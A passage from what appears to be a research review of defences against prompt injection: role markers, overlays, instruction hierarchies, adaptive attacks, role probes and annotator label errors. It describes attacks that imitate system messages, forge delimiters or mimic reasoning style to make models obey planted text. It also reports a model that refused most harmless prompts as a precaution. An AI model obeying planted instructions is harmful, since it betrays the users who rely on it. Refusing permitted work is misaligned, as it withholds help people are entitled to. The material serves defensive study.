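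Results on the other tests were less consistent. Special tokens helped somewhat on TensorTrust, while text delimiters did not. In one part of PIArena, a benchmark of realistic attacks in retrieved passages, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with special tokens, 3.5% of the time with no marker, and never with text delimiters. In the other part that Penman used, all three versions resisted every attack.

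The utility scores suggest that the models were not using the markers as intended. Special tokens make a trusted question easy to tell from a planted one, yet the model still failed to answer almost a third of the trusted ones. In one example, the trusted instruction was to modernize the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* and name London's river. An earlier version of the special-token model rewrote the sentence but left out the river, apparently because it had learned to ignore extra questions regardless of their source.

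The differences in utility between the three versions are not reliable evidence about markers, because utility varied widely during training and Penman reported each version at its best point. The special-token version scored between 20% and 26% at most of the points tested and 69% at only one.

### Markers on a model that does not change

Fine-tuning with LoRA changes how a model treats all text, marked or not. Penman's own method, the semantic overlay, leaves the model's weights alone and changes only its internal state at the marked tokens. A small network at the input of each layer except the first computes the change:

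h ← h + W_out(SiLU(W_g n(h)) ⊙ W_in n(h))

Here h is the model's internal state at a marked token, n(h) is that state rescaled to a standard size, and the three W matrices are the trained weights. SiLU is a smooth function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Text in the prompt cannot add or remove the mark. Any improvement must come through the marked positions, because the rest of the model is unchanged.

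Penman compared the overlay with two simpler changes at the same positions. One adds a constant vector at each layer, much like a role vector. The other, LoReFT, makes a small linear change to the internal state. All three trained on the same examples as the LoRA versions:

| Change at marked tokens | Separation | Utility | AlpacaFarm attacks that succeeded | TensorTrust attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
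| Constant vector at each layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 2.9% | 13.1% |
| LoReFT | 99.0% | 92.8% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0.5% | 6.4% |

All three matched the separation of the LoRA versions and kept the original model's utility. Even the constant vectors achieved most of the overlay's effect. A role signal can therefore be very effective when training has no other way to reduce the loss.

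In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two placements of four new tokens, training only the tokens' vectors and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One version put all four tokens at the start of the prompt, and the other used them to mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the tokens to the boundaries cut the success rate of AlpacaFarm attacks from 23.1% to 0.5%. On SEP, the rate fell from 33.8% to 3.4%. Both versions had the same number of trainable values, so the improvement came from the tokens' placement.

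The overlay also had to leave the marked text readable, and after training the model copied all 500 test passages exactly. But when Penman raised the share of copying exercises in the training data from 4.3% to 10%, separation fell by 3.7 points and attacks on TensorTrust succeeded about twice as often. Marking the passage that contained the answer also reduced question-answering accuracy by about 8 points in prompts of 16,000 tokens or more, though not significantly in shorter ones.

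An earlier overlay also changed the input to the first layer, where the state is just the token's own vector. With that overlay, the model copied only 1.3% of random token strings exactly, compared with 92.7% with the final version. Switching off the first-layer change raised the earlier overlay's figure to 58%. A developer who adds role vectors at the input should check that the model can still identify the tokens.

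Pretraining resembles the LoRA experiments more than the overlay because it can change every weight, so the model can learn to rely on cues other than the marker. Examples like SEP's could reduce this reliance, since only the position of the question determines what the model should do.

### More than two levels of authority

An overlay that means "do not obey" gives only one level of distrust. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system message, settings for each user, the user's message and tool outputs. Each level had its own delimiter tokens and segment vector.

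Their loss is SecAlign's with a minimum margin between the right and wrong answers. If level i should win a conflict with level j, and level 0 has the most authority, the margin is

δ(i, j) = α (j − i)(4 − i)

The margin is larger when the two levels are far apart and when the instruction at risk has high authority. A simpler version leaves out the instruction's authority.

The researchers tested conflicts between all ten pairs of levels, then repeated them as plain text without any markers. They also counted refusals of harmless prompts that looked like the conflicts:

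| Version | Conflicts resolved correctly, with markers | The same conflicts in plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the new delimiters | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Full margin | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Simpler margin | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Simpler margin, no segment vectors | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |

The original model's low score with markers is partly due to the unfamiliar delimiters, since it gave no answer to about half of those prompts. The trained models' scores are more informative. Removing every marker lowered the best version's score by less than five points, and the version with the simpler margin scored higher without markers. These models could evidently resolve most conflicts from the wording and order of the instructions. That ability is useful when nobody is trying to deceive them, but it is less reliable against an attacker, who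 controls the wording.

Without the segment vectors, the model still resolved nearly as many conflicts on average, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. It also handled conflicts between users and tool outputs worse than the untrained model. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that the model could detect a span's delimiters but could not connect the span to a level, so it refused as a precaution. Attack success rates alone would not have revealed these unnecessary refusals. Each result comes from a single training run.

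### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most of the low attack success rates so far come from fixed attacks, which were not designed against the defence being tested. Adaptive attacks usually succeed much more often. The widest test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). According to *Semantic Overlays*, Nasr's team broke twelve recent defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, most with success rates above 90%. Against the fine-tuned models, most successful attacks imitated a system message.

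Chen and colleagues tested their own models against an attacker who has the weights and uses them to search for text that makes the model obey. On AlpacaFarm, this attack succeeded 20.7% of the time against their 8-billion-parameter model and 47.1% against the 70-billion-parameter one. Fixed attacks had succeeded against the larger model only 0.5% of the time.

The attack success rate against the overlay also rose from 0.5% for fixed attacks to 72% for an attacker with the model's weights, on 50 AlpacaFarm items. The attacker could not forge or remove the mark, but succeeded by finding text for which the model's learned response to the mark failed.

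Penman then trained the overlay against simulated attacks that could directly adjust the planted text's internal vectors. After 300 steps of this training, the same search succeeded on 14% of the items. The model clearly followed the attacker's instruction in only one or two of these seven successful cases. Utility on SEP fell by 0.6 points, but the share of random token strings the model copied exactly fell from 92.7% to 28%.

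Attackers can also succeed without access to the weights. When another model repeatedly rewrote the planted instruction after seeing the assistant's answers, it succeeded on 10.8% of 400 items against the overlay, compared with 97% against the original model. A different attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, was tested against an overlay that had already had the extra training. The automatic judges counted 83.6% of items as broken, but after reading the answers, Penman concluded that the model had followed a planted instruction or accepted a planted claim in 31.4%. Many of these attacks stated falsehoods instead of giving orders. A mark that means "do not obey" does not protect against falsehoods, which is another reason to keep belief and obedience separate in a labelling scheme.

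Zhang and colleagues report much lower success rates for attackers who have the model's weights. One attack succeeded 1.4% of the time and another 1.6%, compared with 3.2% and 19.7% against the version fine-tuned without labels. But their attacker searched for one string that worked across many examples, while Chen's team and Penman ran a separate search for each example. The attention penalty could still offer protection, because text that the model barely attends to has little influence, however carefully an attacker words it.

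The adaptive test by Zhao and colleagues was even narrower. Its attacks only forged the delimiters, in ways the training examples had already covered, and succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. This shows that the model could tell real delimiters from forged ones, but not that it would withstand a search for other weaknesses.

Commercial models' results also vary widely between tests. Chen and colleagues planted instructions in the tool messages of two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks succeeded 0.2% and 2.3% of the time on AgentDojo, but 52.6% and 74.6% of the time on SEP. Penman reports that PIArena found rates of 70% for GPT-5, 83% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are complete products with defences that their developers don't fully describe, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training on the instruction hierarchy. They do suggest that a model can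 resist attacks through its tools and still answer a stray question in a document.

Among openly described methods, *SecPO* has some of the strongest recent results on fixed attacks. In Penman's comparison of published figures, it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 26.9% to 0% in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before. On SEP, the attack success rate fell from 98.9% to 1.8%.

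### Labels that are correct by construction

In all of these experiments, the labels are correct because the software that builds the prompt also assigns them. Penman's program marks the passage it inserted, and Zhang's marks the instruction it planted. A model can learn to rely on such labels completely. An annotator model would have to infer its labels from old web pages and would sometimes be wrong, so a model trained on those labels might learn to check each one against the text's wording.

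The labels are also simpler than those in a relabelled corpus. They record source or level of authority, usually for a whole message or document. None of these methods marks a quotation inside a user's message or records who is quoting whom. Zhang's training data comes closest because it marks exact spans, but it marks only attacks.

Every model here had also finished pretraining without the labels, so fine-tuning had to work against whatever behaviour the model had already learned. That might explain why Penman's special-token version dropped so many trusted questions, but the training examples might explain it equally well. To test this, a developer could pretrain one model with role labels and another with uninformative tokens in the same places, then apply Penman's fine-tuning to copies of each, with and without markers. If relabelling works as its supporters hope, adding the marker should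 improve SEP utility and resistance to adaptive attacks more in the model pretrained with role labels. Zhang and colleagues note that their label vectors and attention table could also be included from the start of pretraining, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

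## Tests of how models decide who is speaking

A fine-tuned model can resist an attack without tracking who is speaking, because it may only have learned what attacks look like. To test whether models track the speaker, researchers have examined their internal states, moved text between roles and trained small models from scratch. They mostly find that models judge the speaker partly by wording and position, even when a reliable marker is available.

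### Role probes

Ye and colleagues used role probes to test how models decide who is speaking. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token as it reads. In ordinary conversations, each role's marker appears with that role's writing style, so a probe could learn either. The researchers therefore took web text unrelated to chat and placed copies of each passage inside five different markers: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that some models write before answering). Only the marker differed between copies, so the probe could learn only how the marker changes the activations.

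For a token with activations h, the probe gives each role a probability:

P(role | h) = exp(w_role · h + b_role) / Σ exp(w_r · h + b_r)

The sum runs over all five roles, and w and b are weights learned during training. Ye and colleagues call the probability of "user" the token's Userness.

They then applied the probes to real conversations. In one about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the whole conversation was placed inside a user message, the reasoning still scored 85%. A larger test used 200 conversations and four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. User messages placed inside tool markers still had a Userness of 76% to 88%, and their score for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

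The probes had learned only from markers, yet they responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent a role's marker and its style as the same feature, and that style affects this feature more strongly than the marker does. If so, a marker introduced in post-training acts on a feature that wording already activates, and the two can conflict.

Position matters too. The score for the system role falls steadily further into a prompt, and inserting more system markers did not raise it.

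Userness also predicts whether an attack will work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the planted command the same and varied only the text that introduced it. They measured Userness on the command itself, before the model had written anything. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

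These probes are less dependable as attack detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and reported AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Edelman and colleagues got much better results by training probes on whole conversations filled with random tokens, which have no style to learn from. Their detector compares the probe's reading with the true role, which is always available from the software running the model. It caught over 99% of successful impersonations with no false alarms, but it can't detect attacks that don't impersonate anyone.

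### Whether role confusion causes obedience

Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b, one of the original four models, and got results in the same direction. Because a score that predicts attack success might only correlate with the real cause, Mogford then tried to change the role the model assigned to the text without changing the text itself.

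The test used 16 harmful requests accompanied by text in the style of the model's own reasoning. The attack worked 75% of the time with this text and 25% of the time when the text was reworded in a plainer style. Mogford first tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. Steering raised the plain version's score for the reasoning role to match the styled version's, but the plain version still worked 25% of the time.

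The steering was too weak to show whether the role score affected behaviour, so the apparent lack of effect is inconclusive. As a control, Mogford built a second vector from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed the outcome. It lowered the styled version's success rate only from 75% to 62%. Pushing the plain version towards compliance should have raised its success rate, but the rate fell from 25% to 19%.

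Mogford also tried patching, which replaces activations with those from another run. Inserting the plain version's activations into the styled run cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Neither method settled the question. Mogford doubted that role confusion was the cause because about 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the directions the probe uses, and because the probe no longer predicted success when Mogford held style fixed.

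In reply, Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure role confusion but don't control it. The paper's causal claim was about the confusion itself, and Ye defended it with a version of instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't change a suspected cause directly but can find something else that shifts it. In the 1,000 attempts, the introductory text shifted the perceived role while the command stayed the same. The perceived role was measured before the model obeyed or refused, so obedience could not have affected the measurement. Any hidden common cause would have to be affected by both real markers and claims about who was speaking, and would also have to affect obedience. Ye argued that such a cause would be role perception or a part of it.

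The argument works only if the introductory text affects obedience solely by changing the role the model perceives. Some introductions may also make a command more noticeable or urgent. Ye conceded that the reasoning-style experiment was harder to defend because rewording changes many things at once.

Steering worked in a later experiment on gpt-oss-20b. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations when the surrounding text attributed a command to a user and when it attributed the same command to a tool. Adding the vector to the tool version raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%, and subtracting it from the user version reduced the rate to almost zero. The experiment used 50 runs at each steering strength. This is the best evidence so far that role confusion causes obedience, although the vector includes everything that the attribution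 changes, which may be more than role.

The role direction's effect on behaviour may not hold for every model. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that subtracts a direction from the activations of tool results. The role direction affected whether gpt-oss-20b followed injected instructions, but not whether Qwen3-30B did. Both the failed and the successful steering experiments used gpt-oss-20b, so the causal evidence comes largely from one model.

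A direction that separates two cases well can be a poor way to change a model's behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system and user messages in Llama-3.1-8B. The model followed the system message only 10% of the time. A probe predicted which message it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from features of the prompt alone. On four of the conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Steering along the average of four separate probes raised it to 53.0%.

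In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a role label. A user's message contained a command, such as a sum to calculate, and asked the model either to carry it out or to summarise it. Probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed from training to testing. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. These models therefore represent something like the difference between giving a command and mentioning one. But the probe read the last token before the reply, so it may have detected which task the user wanted rather than whether the command was given or only mentioned.

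The same team took pairs of prompts requesting different tools and swapped the part of their activations that lay along this role direction. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the swap never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time. A developer checking a relabelled model with a probe could therefore read role clearly in layers where changing it had no effect. Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so the direction evidently carries more than role.

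### Shortcuts from task type and position

Fine-tuning can improve resistance to attacks while making a model less sensitive to role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. They then gave it restrictions from a developer and a sentence cancelling them, which the model should accept only if it came from the developer. The fine-tuned model refused the restricted request 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so its responses depended more on who was speaking.

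To study this without teaching a model what attacks look like, the team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. Each had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read as either material for the task or a separate request. The correct answer always treated it as material. The model became much better at resisting attacks, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them.

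Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. The model's resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system message rose from 33% to 96%. The model then turned out to rely on another shortcut, obeying whatever came nearest the beginning of the prompt. In one test, putting a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" before the real task reduced the share of attacks it resisted from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens, or just changing the position numbers the model receives for each token, had a similar effect.

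Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining is partly responsible. Models are very good at recognising the first tokens of a text, but their training includes far fewer examples of chat markers. This supports adding markers in pretraining, although the team did not test it.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) examined position, role and wording separately in 14 open models. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with short, conflicting instructions, such as different formats for the same field name. They moved each instruction between the system message, the user message, a tool result and a saved note without changing its text. Software scored almost 1.9 million replies.

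When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Qwen 3 models followed an operator's instruction at the start of the system message over conflicting later lines 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models did so 12% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, whose developer trained them to rank sources, did so 63% and 76% of the time. These figures exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

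To isolate the marker's effect, the researchers put the same labelled instruction first in either the system message or a user message. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the instruction succeeded less often in the system message in every model, by 6 to 49 percentage points. No model showed this drop on formatting tasks, which had no tools. The drop may have occurred because chat templates also put tool descriptions in the system message, so the two versions differed in more than their marker.

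Markers do have some effect on how models respond. When the operator's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time with the developer marker and 54% to 63% of the time when the same text had a user marker. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) likewise finds that a marker affects whether models point out an error in otherwise identical text. A marker's effect depends on the model's training and on the other cues present.

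### A toy model of pretraining

Edelman and colleagues' toy experiment came closest to testing how role structure in pretraining affects a model. It used small transformers with two or three layers. Each message in the invented conversations came from a user, a tool or the model itself, with words drawn at random from a fixed distribution. User and tool messages had different distributions, which stood in for style. The model's messages had one distribution for replies to users and another for replies to tools. To predict a reply, the transformer had to identify whether the previous message came from a user or a tool.

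Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, 90% of documents had no markers and 10% had imitable ones. The loss covered every token.
2. In instruction tuning, all conversations had proper special tokens, and the loss covered only the model's replies.
3. In adversarial training, half the documents contained messages written in the other role's style. The correct reply still depended on the true role.

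The researchers then tested whether each model's predicted words were closer to a reply to a user or a reply to a tool. The table shows what happened when the two cues disagreed:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Message in the other role's style | Fooled | Correct |
| Imitation markers, original style | Correct | Fooled |
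| Imitation markers and the other role's style | Fooled | Usually fooled |

Pretraining favoured style because most documents offered no other cue, and the clean conversations in instruction tuning gave the model little reason to change.

The theoretical part of the paper gives a way to write this down. A token x is evidence for a user if users write it more often than tools do:

ℓ(x) = log [p_user(x) / p_tool(x)]

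For text written by users, the average of ℓ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is larger the more the styles differ. Let C be the average evidence from nearby tokens, and let r be +1 for a user marker and −1 for a tool marker. In simplified form, the model's score is

z = (1 − w)C + wr

A positive score means "user" and a negative one means "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model relies on the marker. If C and r always have the same sign, every value of w gives the right answer.

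Adversarial training made C misleading in many examples, so the model had to rely more on markers. But neither later stage contained an imitation marker, so neither penalised the model for relying on the kind that appeared in pretraining.

The researchers tried only one pretraining mixture, and their two styles differed only in word frequencies. The experiment therefore does not show how much of either preference in large models comes from pretraining.

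### Limited transfer in a large model

To test for the same pattern in large models, the researchers asked them directly who had sent a passage. In one version, the researchers merged several real messages into one, so that the style pointed to the wrong sender. In the other, every message contained random web text, and imitation markers suggested a false boundary. Style misled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by style but failed on the markers. These results depended on the question's wording, so they don't reliably rank the models.

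The team then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one on examples with misleading style and the other on examples with imitation markers. The table shows how often each copy named the right sender, using kinds of imitation that neither had seen in training:

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading style | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
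| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle new examples of the confusion it had trained on, but improved little or not at all on the other. The model was evidently capable of both tasks, but each copy learned to ignore only the cue that its training examples had made unreliable.

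This may explain why attacks that combine both cues still work on models trained to resist injections. On office tasks in AgentDojo, six commercial models carried out an injected task 63% to 104% as often as when the real user requested it. The attacker could insert any text into a tool result, including characters that some software would block, but could not insert real special tokens.

### What a transformer can represent

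Two of the mathematical results mentioned earlier seem to conflict on whether a model could solve this problem. The impossibility theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* applies when trusted and untrusted text go through the same network, nothing in the design enforces a separation between them, and decisions such as whether to call a tool come from that network. Edelman and colleagues' two-layer transformer meets the first two conditions, yet it identifies the speaker correctly in every conversation up to a chosen length, whatever text an attacker adds.

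The first theorem concerns a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions about refusals, tools and memory are the same for any two untrusted inputs that mean the same thing, however they are worded or encoded. The argument has three steps:

1. The model has to infer from its internal representations whether text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between their representations. TV is 1 only if the two sets of representations do not overlap, so any overlap means some errors.
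2. Untrusted text can affect decisions, because the model has to read it to be useful.
3. The same meaning can be encoded in unlimited ways, and training covers a finite number of them. Good behaviour in training therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The overlap in the first step is partly an assumption. A word has the same initial vector wherever it appears, so overlap is certain at the input. Deeper in the network, a word's representation also depends on its context, and the theorem assumes that some overlap remains. The paper supports this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, in which system prompts and user messages differed most at layer 8 and less in later layers. But the paper's distance measure can be small even for groups that do not overlap.

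The assumption fails for the network that Edelman and colleagues construct. Its first layer checks whether the token just before each role word, such as "user" or "tool", is a real special token. The second layer finds the latest role word that passed. If an attacker writes "user" in a web page, the word has the same initial vector as it would in a real marker, but it fails the check. The resulting score is always on the correct side of zero by more than ½, so the representations for the two speakers never overlap.

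The theorem counts special tokens as forgeable because an attacker could include them in the input. An attacker can forge tags in ordinary text this way, but not special tokens if the software handles untrusted text properly. The paper exempts designs in which every token carries a tag that users cannot write and the network cannot alter. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to reconcile with the two-layer result. It argues that an attacker can always fool a model that separates commands from data by content alone, unless something outside the model keeps a record of the source that the attacker cannot forge.

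The two theorems also concern different abilities. Even if a model always identifies the speaker correctly, the wording of a web page could still sway its decisions, so the two-layer proof does not show that prompt injection is preventable. The inseparability argument also has a gap in its third step, which shows that finite training cannot guarantee correct behaviour on every encoding, but not that every trained model must fail on at least one.

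The main obstacle to identifying speakers is what training rewards. A small transformer can represent the right rule, and Qwen3.5-27B learned to ignore either false cue when its training examples required it to. Edelman and colleagues do not prove that a model would learn the right rule from ordinary training, and their results suggest that it usually learns an easier one. The inseparability theorem is a good reason not to expect guarantees about obedience from training alone, including training on relabelled text.

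### Examples where marker and style disagree

A model can ignore speaker markers if style always identifies the same speaker. The corpus therefore needs passages where the marker and the style point to different speakers and the text that follows depends on who is really speaking.

Some web text already contains passages whose style doesn't match their source. In the forum thread about the letting agent, the quoted email sounds like a direct request, but other forum members would answer the tenant's question instead of paying rent into the new account. A marker that separates the email from the tenant's words would help a model predict those answers. An annotator that judges by style would be most likely to mislabel these passages, which would remove the mismatch between style and labelled source from the corpus.

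Placing text inside the wrong marker would not achieve this alone, because the next word in a passage that sounds like a user will usually also sound like a user, whatever the marker. Ordinary next-token prediction therefore keeps rewarding attention to style. The toy experiment avoided this problem in its later stages by training only on replies, which depended on the true role. A developer could similarly include the responses to a passage in the training text, and perhaps give them more weight in the loss.

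The corpus would also need imitation markers inside correctly marked text. Scraped chat logs contain many imitation markers, but the words after a typed "user" label usually sound like a user's, so treating the label as real improves the model's predictions. The logs would have to appear within larger documents whose later text treats them as records of other people's conversations.

Position also needs to vary, or a model might learn to obey whichever marked passage comes first. Each of these additions removes a known shortcut, but both Edelman's and Wang's teams warn that a model may learn a different one.

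As an alternative, Wang and colleagues tried to make the true boundary easier to detect. They left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system and user messages, so that every token's position helped to show its role. Without swapped training examples, this raised Llama's resistance to the system-message extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, and a Gemma model's from 70% to 92%. Training the vectors of the existing marker tokens raised resistance only to 35% and 75%. These results favour signals carried by every token, such as role vectors, over markers that appear only at boundaries. However, the attacks did not include imitations of special tokens.

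Edelman's toy model could be used to test the main idea with little compute. A researcher could keep the two later training stages the same and compare three versions of pretraining: the original mixture, one with real special tokens in every document, and one that also includes mismatched styles and imitation markers. If the case for relabelling is right, the model trained on the third version should misidentify the speaker least often after the same post-training. If the second version does no better than the original, adding correct labels to a corpus is unlikely to be enough.

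## Errors in model-made labels

An annotator model will get some labels wrong, and how much these errors matter depends on their cause. Random errors are equally likely on all spans with the same true label. Systematic errors follow some property of the text. For example, an annotator might mark every imperative as an instruction to an AI, including those in recipes and on road signs. Planted errors occur when someone words a text so that the annotator will mislabel it.

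### A filter trained on GPT-4's labels

*CommandSans* is the closest existing example of a model labelling instructions span by span. GPT-4 tagged 2,000 samples from OpenOrca, a set of instruction-tuning examples, and 2,000 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers tool use. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to tag anything meant to make an AI assistant act, whatever its grammatical form, and to leave out sentences addressed to people, quoted examples of prompts and general discussion of tasks. In one training example, an email asks its recipient to make a payment, but the only tagged text is a note near the end that tells the recipient's email assistant to send out bank statements.

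The researchers reviewed 100 samples from each labelling run and found fewer than 5% mislabelled on average. This is a good result, but the samples were small, and five errors in 100 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%. The figure also doesn't separate missed instructions from false flags.

One filter was a small encoder trained on the labels to delete AI instructions from tool outputs. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the assistant, it cut the attack success rate from 34.7% to 5.8%. A second filter, trained on coarser labels that marked a whole inserted text as either an attack or harmless, cut the rate only to 21.9%. The two filters also had different training texts, so the finer labels may not explain the whole gap.

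On AgentDojo tool outputs, 95% of the tokens the filter marked as instructions were correct, and it found 75% of the instruction tokens. On data from a test in which security experts tried to get past the filter, it found only 41% of the instruction tokens. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for both scores, so mistakes that the filter learned from GPT-4 would be counted as correct.

Correct labels on unsuitable text can also do harm. In one version of the filter, adding 3,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that keeps instructions and data clearly apart, lowered the share of instruction tokens found on AgentDojo from 60% to 25%.

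### Accuracy on quotations and mentions

Role labels also depend on working out who is speaking. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, trained encoders to match quotations to speakers, using more than 35,000 hand-labelled quotations from 22 English novels:

| How the narrator introduces the speaker | Best encoder | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
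| By name | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| By a pronoun or description | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Not at all | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| All quotations | 94.5% | 89.8% |

Accuracy was lowest where the wording didn't identify the speaker. The models had a list of each novel's characters, but an annotator reading a forum thread would have no such list.

An annotator must also distinguish using words from mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested GPT-4 on replies that repeated hateful or false claims to rebut them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. It made the opposite error only about 4% of the time. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

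Newer models are probably better at telling the use of a slur from its condemnation. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a test of 416 sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English. Some came in pairs, with one sentence using a slur against a woman and the other condemning the same slur. A frontier language model labelled every sentence correctly, but it had helped to create the test, and the sentences followed only 40 patterns.

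On real text, models still sometimes attribute quoted or reported statements to whoever repeats them. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed only moderately with human labellers (Cohen's kappa of 0.49). In one error, it apparently attributed an insult in a quoted post to the person replying. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar failure in a group of AI agents. When an agent reported a teammate's false claim, the model checking the agent's output counted the claim as the agent's own.

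### Rare labels and false flags

Instructions to an AI are probably rare in ordinary web text, so most flags can be wrong even if the annotator rarely flags other text by mistake. Suppose that 1% of one million spans are instructions to an AI. An annotator that finds 95% of them labels 9,500 correctly. If it also flags 2% of the other 990,000 spans, it adds 19,800 false labels, and only 32% of its flags are right. Its overall accuracy is still 98%, slightly below the 99% it would score by never flagging anything.

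If π is the share of spans that are AI instructions, r the share of these that the annotator finds and f its false-flag rate, then

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The annotator can flag a span only when it is more confident, which reduces false flags but misses more instructions. With invented but plausible rates, the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold | Instructions found | False-flag rate | Instructions missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
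|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Medium | 85% | 0.5% | 1,500 | 4,950 | 63% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 990 | 88% |

To find 95% of the instructions and have 90% of its flags right, the annotator would need a false-flag rate of about 0.11%.

A strict threshold is probably better for relabelling. If two thirds of the spans with a marker are ordinary text, the new model will learn that the marker means little. A missed instruction does less damage if the software has already labelled the whole page as outside text.

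Some annotators are already too strict. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelling Bengali social media often chose default answers such as "No" or "Neutral". On average, they missed 80% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of the 35 marked as sarcastic. Prompts can contribute to this. In the humility study, GPT-4.1's prompt included an instruction to choose "Neutral" when in doubt, and most of the model's errors were wrong "Neutral" labels.

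### How much label noise training tolerates

Random errors weaken a training signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, express this with a formula that also applies to labels. Let y be 1 for an AI instruction and 0 for anything else, let ρ₊ be the false-flag rate, and let ρ₋ be the share of instructions the annotator misses. If errors depend only on y, the average label is

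E[label | y] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) y

As long as the term in brackets is positive, the annotator flags true instructions more often than other spans, and a model with enough data can learn the difference. When errors are systematic, ρ₊ varies with the text. If it is close to 1 for recipes, a recipe step almost always gets the same label as a command to an AI. More data from the same annotator won't correct this error, and a more capable model will reproduce it more accurately.

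Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They fine-tuned an encoder on 2,818 examples labelled by a language model, mostly customer-support messages, after replacing some labels with wrong ones:

| Labels replaced | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
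| 20%, with the option most easily confused with the right one | 79.4% |

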